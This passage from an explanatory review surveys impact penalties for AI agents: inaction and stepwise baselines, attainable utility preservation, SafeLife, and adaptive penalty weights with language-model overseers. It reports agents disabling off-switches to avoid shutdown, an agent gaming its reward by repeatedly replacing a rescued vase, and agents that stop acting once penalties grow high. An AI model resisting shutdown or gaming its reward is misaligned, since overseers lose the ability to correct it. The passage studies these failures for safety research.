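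The exact method ran out of memory on Soko-coin with three boxes. A neural-network approximation could handle that puzzle but averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. With two boxes, the averages were 0.53 and 2. The approximation prevented about two-thirds of the side effects with three boxes and about three-quarters with two. These results are more informative about practical use than the 2018 ones because the researchers chose λ without using a hidden safety score. They took the highest value that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or at least 90% of it for the neural network.

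### The open door

Krakovna and colleagues favored the stepwise baseline in their first paper, but in 2020 they recommended the inaction baseline, which assumes the agent does nothing from the start. In their example, an agent must open the front door to go to the store, and wind will knock over a vase inside if the door stays open. With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once the door is open, doing nothing would lead to the broken vase, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving the door open. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a house whose door never opened, so the agent has a reason to close the door, a kind of offsetting that people want.

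Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), gave a deadlier version in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An agent driving a car accelerates toward its destination while a pedestrian crosses at a red light ahead. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, and braking would count as a deviation from it.

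The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts this baseline because it penalizes each action only once and never penalizes inaction.

Returning to the inaction baseline brings back the problem of the rescued vase. Krakovna proposes fixing the task reward by rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is intact, rather than for the act of removing it. Krakovna told AXRP that in the first version of the Vase environment, the agent repeatedly put the vase on the belt and took it off again to collect more reward, which was an early sign that the reward was at fault.

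### Objections and replies

Lindner and colleagues agree that some offsetting is desirable, but they see three problems with this answer. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may outweigh the harm in some of the states that follow. Second, many tasks have no moment of completion, and the agent receives its reward bit by bit. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being shut down. Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, added that the best consequences of a task can be impossible to list. If an agent cures cancer, everything the survivors go on to do is a deviation from the world in which the agent did nothing.

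Several methods could let the agent close the door without letting it break the vase. Krakovna suggested restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward, so that the baseline includes the rescued vase. This requires rewards that are rare and mark real achievements. Lindner and colleagues would use a causal graph, a map of which events cause which, to stop the agent from undoing anything that follows from reaching its goal. The agent could still close the door, because opening it is a step toward reaching the store, not a result of getting there. But someone has to supply the graph, and the method doesn't yet cover tasks without a distinct goal.

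Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, propose comparing a plan of limited length with doing nothing over the same period. The agent could close the door within that period, but would have no incentive to reverse an old change that people had come to rely on. The penalty would miss harms that appear after the period ends. Of these proposals, restarting the baseline requires the least from the designer, but it fails for the tasks Lindner and colleagues had in mind, which have no clear achievements.

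Another objection is that doing nothing can be dangerous. An agent that stops steering on a highway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that on a winding road the stepwise baseline is a crash at every moment, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. A baseline of inaction from the start is no better if the agent took over from a human while the car was moving. Inaction rollouts have a similar defect, because they simulate an agent that jumps and then does nothing to prepare for its landing. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

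Krakovna and colleagues replied in 2020 that a baseline should represent what happens by default, which need not be safe, because the agent doesn't cause it. This is reasonable for a robot in a room where someone else breaks a vase, but it works poorly for a driver, whose letting go of the wheel would cause the crash. A designer could write a safer default, such as following the road, but would need a new one for each kind of task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a more general candidate, Kosoy's 2021 proposal to measure an agent's performance against that of one that always delegates to a human. For a car, this default would be much safer than letting go of the wheel, provided that a human is ready to drive.

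For software agents, the no-op can be set by agreement. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which sets out a way to price the risk of an agent's actions, uses a contract to specify the no-op in advance. The contract also lists which outside systems count, such as financial ledgers and production databases. The operator therefore can't see the price and then choose whichever comparison makes an action look cheapest. A no-op defined this way suits databases better than cars, because a database usually stays unchanged if the agent sends no command.

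Chaotic environments raise a harder problem because even moving around can alter the weather months later, so almost any action leads to a world very different from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues argue that a high λ will then stop the agent from acting at all, while a low λ will allow real harms along with the harmless changes. Better prediction worsens the problem because the agent foresees more of the differences. Describing the world more coarsely helps only partly, since even a coarse description would show a change in the weather.

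Armstrong and Levinstein had anticipated this with an example in which an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on the day of a very close election. The voter's mood changes and a different candidate wins. They would not count this as high impact, because the AI could not have predicted it. They would compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of particular histories. If the AI could foresee the result and served apricots to swing the election, the probabilities would differ, so the penalty would apply. Lindner and colleagues recommend developing this idea, which, to their knowledge, nobody had turned into a working penalty by 2021.

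However, comparing averages can miss interference. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a human who walks into a room 10% of the time and knocks over a vase. The agent should neither stop the human nor break the vase itself. Suppose it stops the human every time and breaks the vase on one in nine of the remaining occasions. The vase still breaks 10% of the time, so comparing only that probability would show no impact. To catch this, the penalty must compare each case with what would have happened in that same case. A simulator can do this by replaying the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues did not know how to do it in the real world.

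## Preserving the ability to pursue other goals: attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other objectives, whereas relative reachability counts the states the agent can still reach. The paper treats reward design as a game with many rounds, in which the designer sees the agent's mistakes and corrects the reward function. A mistake does lasting damage if it leaves the agent unable to pursue the correct objective, as when a factory robot breaks a machine it will need tomorrow. Nobody can specify the correct objective in advance, but an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary objectives will often stay able to pursue the correct one too.

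### The penalty and its scale

The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions, which serve only to measure impact. For each one the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), its attainable utility after taking action a in state s, meaning the most discounted reward it could still collect under that function. With ∅ for the no-op, the penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summed over the auxiliary functions.

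This sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, so Turner and colleagues divide it by the total attainable utility after a no-op:

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The agent then maximizes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

Suppose a robot can either take a short path and break a vase or take a detour around it. Its auxiliary functions reward charging its battery, arranging flowers and tidying the room.

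| | No-op | Break the vase | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Arranging flowers | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Tidying | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| PENALTY | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| PENALTY / SCALE | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

At λ = 0.67, the penalty is about 0.20 for breaking the vase and about 0.03 for the detour. If the short path is worth 0.1 more in task reward, its total is −0.10 and the detour's is −0.03, so the robot takes the detour. Any λ above 0.4 gives the same result.

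The scaling also sets an upper limit on λ. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can then earn no auxiliary reward, so every Qᵢ falls to 0 and PENALTY equals SCALE. The reward for finishing is therefore 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, this reward is negative, and the agent does better by never reaching the goal.

### Why gains count as impact

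Relative reachability ignores gains, but AUP penalizes them as heavily as losses. Penalizing gains discourages an agent from avoiding shutdown, even though designers don't mind if it becomes better able to do what they want. Suppose people are about to switch an agent off to correct its reward function. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to collect any reward, so its attainable utilities after a no-op are close to zero. Hiding in the factory would raise nearly all of them. AUP would therefore penalize hiding heavily, while a measure that counts only losses wouldn't penalize it at all. AUP also discourages the agent from switching itself off unasked, since that would greatly reduce its attainable utilities.

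Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that in a range of environments most reward functions have an optimal policy that avoids shutdown. This helps explain why escaping shutdown changes the value an agent could attain under even arbitrary auxiliary functions. Turner nevertheless presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact, not as a reliable way to stop agents from seeking power.

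The comparison must also extend far enough into the future. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. After a single no-op, it could still disable the switch next, so its attainable utility has hardly fallen. If the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. Running the inaction rollouts past the deadline corrects this.

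A different approach is to train agents to be neutral about how long they run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines what such agents give up. In the paper, an ordinary agent presses a button that delays shutdown and so collects more coins, while a neutral agent picks at random between a short run and a long one and collects what it can in whichever it picks. The neutral agent's loss has no upper limit, because a designer can make any number of coins available in the extra time. An AUP agent with rollouts and a high enough λ would also forgo those coins.

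### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, each with one possible side effect. In Options, the agent could trap a crate in a corner, and in Damage it could bump into a pacing human. In Correction, it could reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch, so the best outcome was to leave the task unfinished. In Offset, it could have an incentive to put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and in Interference it could block a pallet on its way to a human. The main agents used 30 randomly generated auxiliary functions and a λ of 0.67.

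| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, no rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
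| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Relative reachability failed two of the five tests because Turner and colleagues ran it with an inaction baseline and a measure that ignores gains, not because it counts states. AUP failed Offset when they gave it the same baseline, and it failed Correction when they made it ignore gains. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with AUP's baseline and absolute measure.

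AUP's clearer advantage is that it requires less computation. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, while as few as five random auxiliary functions were enough for AUP in Options. None of these functions was specifically about crates. The researchers attribute this result to correlation between attainable utilities: a crate stuck in a corner makes many different goals harder to achieve.

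The agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. The version without rollouts learned by trial and error, and it disabled its off-switch unless λ was above 1. In that range, agents stop finishing ordinary tasks.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbors they have. The agent earns points for creating or removing patterns of cells. Its reward function ignores fragile green patterns nearby, and a small disturbance can spread through them. A hidden score compares the green cells at the end with those that would have existed if the agent had never acted. Wainwright and Eckersley reserved this score for testing, because an agent trained on it could learn to spare green cells without learning to avoid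 side effects in general.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary function. An agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each observation into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning its attainable utility under this reward, then usually 3.9 million on the task while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The researchers compared AUP with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with no impact penalty, and with PPO plus a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state.

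| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO | Plain state-change penalty, relative to AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy | 28% | higher | also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove patterns, easy | about 75% | similar | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create patterns, random growth | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

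The plain penalty prevented more side effects than AUP on two of the four tasks. Turner and colleagues explain that nothing in those two worlds changes on its own, so a penalty on all change is almost the same as the hidden score. In the last task, new yellow cells keep appearing at random, and the agent with the plain penalty wandered erratically. This task is the best evidence for AUP because real environments also change without the agent.

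AUP's higher reward probably comes from its light penalties for reversible changes. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, its attainable utility in the two states differs by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), for any reward between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.97, as in these experiments, moving a crate that takes five steps to put back can change an auxiliary value by at most 4.7. An irreversible change could change it by as much as 33.

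A weakness of the tests is that the researchers scored agents on their training levels, typically eight. SafeLife generates new levels automatically so that agents can't succeed by memorizing a layout. On the easy creation task, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels. Even at its worst setting, AUP caused fewer side effects than PPO for every number of levels, including when each episode used a new one. Using four or eight auxiliary functions worked worse than using one, the reverse of the gridworld result, and the researchers could not explain why.

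### Telling good effects from bad

AUP measures how much an agent's prospects change, but not whether people would welcome the change. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a chemical plant that produces a little toxic waste rather than a lot of harmless oxygen. They note that a designer could address the problem by choosing suitable auxiliary functions. For example, if one of the functions rewarded clean water, AUP would penalize the toxic waste. But auxiliary functions that accurately reflect people's values in every state are as hard to write as the full reward function that the designer couldn't write.

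One reply is that the agent doesn't need to know the true objective yet. Turner's thesis models side effects as a game in which a person reveals that objective only after the agent starts acting. Until then, the agent does best by staying able to perform well under many plausible objectives. This is a good argument for caution with a crate or a vase, but a weaker one for the chemical plant, which would release its waste before anyone revealed the objective.

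Another reply is to learn which effects matter. Shah and colleagues inferred this from the initial state of the environment, though only for things people had some occasion to disturb. Lindner and colleagues also describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent asks a human overseer which features it may change, choosing the most informative questions. They suggest that the agent could also ask when an action's impact penalty is high. If an agent running a plant found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, it would then ask for permission instead of forgoing the benefit. Asking is the most promising of these replies, provided that someone is available to answer and understands the consequences.

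Telling agents about the consequences of their actions may also help them avoid harm without a penalty. *The Helpful Agent Problem* reports that penalizing harmful favors also made agents less cooperative. The researchers also tried automatic feedback that identified which code had broken another team's tests. The results suggest that agents can keep granting favors and choose safer ways to do so.

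A simpler fix is to penalize only changes for the worse. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* does this by averaging the negative changes across several value functions. But if the agent has an off-switch, this could bring back the failure in Correction, because escaping shutdown counts as an improvement and so would not be penalized.

### Other people's options

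Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) object in *Be Considerate* that AUP and relative reachability account for only the agent's own future abilities. In their example, two agents must each make a box in a factory that has only one key. If one agent leaves with the key, only that agent can still open the factory.

Their remedy adds other agents' prospects to the reward. When the first agent finishes in state s′, it receives an extra

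γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′),

where each V is a possible value function for someone who may act later, P(V) is its probability, and α₂ is a "caring coefficient". In a version where both agents act at once, the first agent receives α₂ times the second one's expected reward at every step. The results depended on α₂:

| α₂ | First agent's behavior | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
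| below 0.011 | keeps the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | lets the other go first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second agent's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Waiting lowers the first agent's reward by another 8 and raises the second agent's by 8, so it is worthwhile only when α₂ exceeds 1.

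A defender of AUP could answer that the correct objective already includes other people's needs, and that AUP preserves the agent's ability to serve them. But the agent with the key in its pocket is still able to return it while its colleague waits outside, so preserving that ability doesn't ensure that people's needs are met. The objection therefore succeeds wherever people need to use the same things as the agent.

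Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't explain how their method would obtain realistic value functions for other people, or how to compare rewards that different people measure on different scales. Caring about one person can also harm another. In one of their simulations, an agent that gave a gardener's interests a high weight fenced off the garden, which forced a third agent to take a longer route. The original formula also counts effects on others only when the agent finishes, so an agent that expects a bad result may avoid finishing.

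### Setting the penalty weight

AUP does not specify how to set λ. Turner and colleagues interpret it loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the reward function might be, and suggest lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of useful values may be narrow, so a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps could jump from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. In SafeLife, a final λ of 0.5 made the agent more cautious than the default of 0.1, and at higher values the agent stopped moving. *RLVP* (2026) reports an extreme case of this "inaction trap", in which training on a penalty alone, without any reward for the outcome, reduced task success to zero in every run.

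One solution is to derive the impact weight from a bound on task utility. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent designed to accept correction and shutdown. It ranks five objectives: deferring to humans, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having low impact and doing the task. The low-impact objective adapts AUP to agents that cannot observe everything by comparing expected auxiliary rewards under the agent's beliefs. If task utility always lies between −B and B, no action can gain more than 2B on the task. An action with an impact of at least c is then never worthwhile if the impact weight is more than 2B/c times the task weight. If B is 1 and c is 0.05, that threshold is 40 times the task weight.

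Nayebi proves that in a one-round game the resulting agent always waits for human approval and leaves the off-switch working. For longer games, the proof gives an upper bound on the probability of failure when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly. However, no task reward can justify an impact of size c, a drawback shared by a strict rule against irreversible changes. Nayebi also leaves open how to measure impact, as AUP defines it, for agents that use tools for hours or choose among a very large number of actions.

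Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, likewise finds that a fixed penalty can be enough if the agent's own values are bounded. Without a bound, a large enough reward outweighs any penalty, so Balogh uses a veto that removes unacceptable actions from the agent's choices. Networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes of a small simulated world. But the veto relies on a fixed list of harms, so it would miss side effects that nobody foresaw.

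Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May, adjust λ while the agent is running. They also replace AUP's value functions with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models or any other function that assigns a number to an action. The penalty adds up how differently each overseer qᵢ scores an action and a cautious baseline action a₀:

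Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

The agent picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λₜ · Δ(s, a), where U is its own score for the action. After observing a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1, the system updates the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

Here α is the violation rate the designer will tolerate and η is the step size. With both at 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a step without one lowers it by 0.01, so λ holds steady when one step in ten contains a violation.

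Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over n steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

where λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline action. The guarantee is loose at first. If λ̄ is 1, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, the extra term is 11 percentage points after 100 steps and about 0.1 after 10,000.

They tested the method on two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of games with moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each option for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The averages over ten runs of 100 steps were:

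| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violation rates stayed close to the targets in both games, but caution reduced performance much more in *Pendragon Rising*. In a separate test, weaker overseers also kept the violation rate of a coding agent with harmful instructions close to the target.

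Overman and Bayati compared their adaptive agent with ordinary AUP, with λ fixed at 0.2, in a gridworld where wildlife is dense in summer and sparse in winter. Ordinary AUP did more harm than the adaptive agent in summer (88 against 61) but less in winter (19 against 55), when it mostly stood still and visited 19 cells against the adaptive agent's 36. The adaptive agent did slightly more harm in total (116 against 107), but it had the advantage of being more cautious in summer, when the risk was higher.

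This is the best available answer to the problem of choosing λ, but the designer must now supply a way to recognize each violation after it happens. In the MACHIAVELLI tests, Sonnet 4.5 labeled the violations, and the same labels determined the baseline action. A side effect that nobody thought to label would never raise λ, although an overseer might still object to the action that caused it. The guarantee also applies to an average rate of violations, so an agent could stay within a 5% target and still delete a production database. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the guarantee is poorly suited to rare catastrophes.
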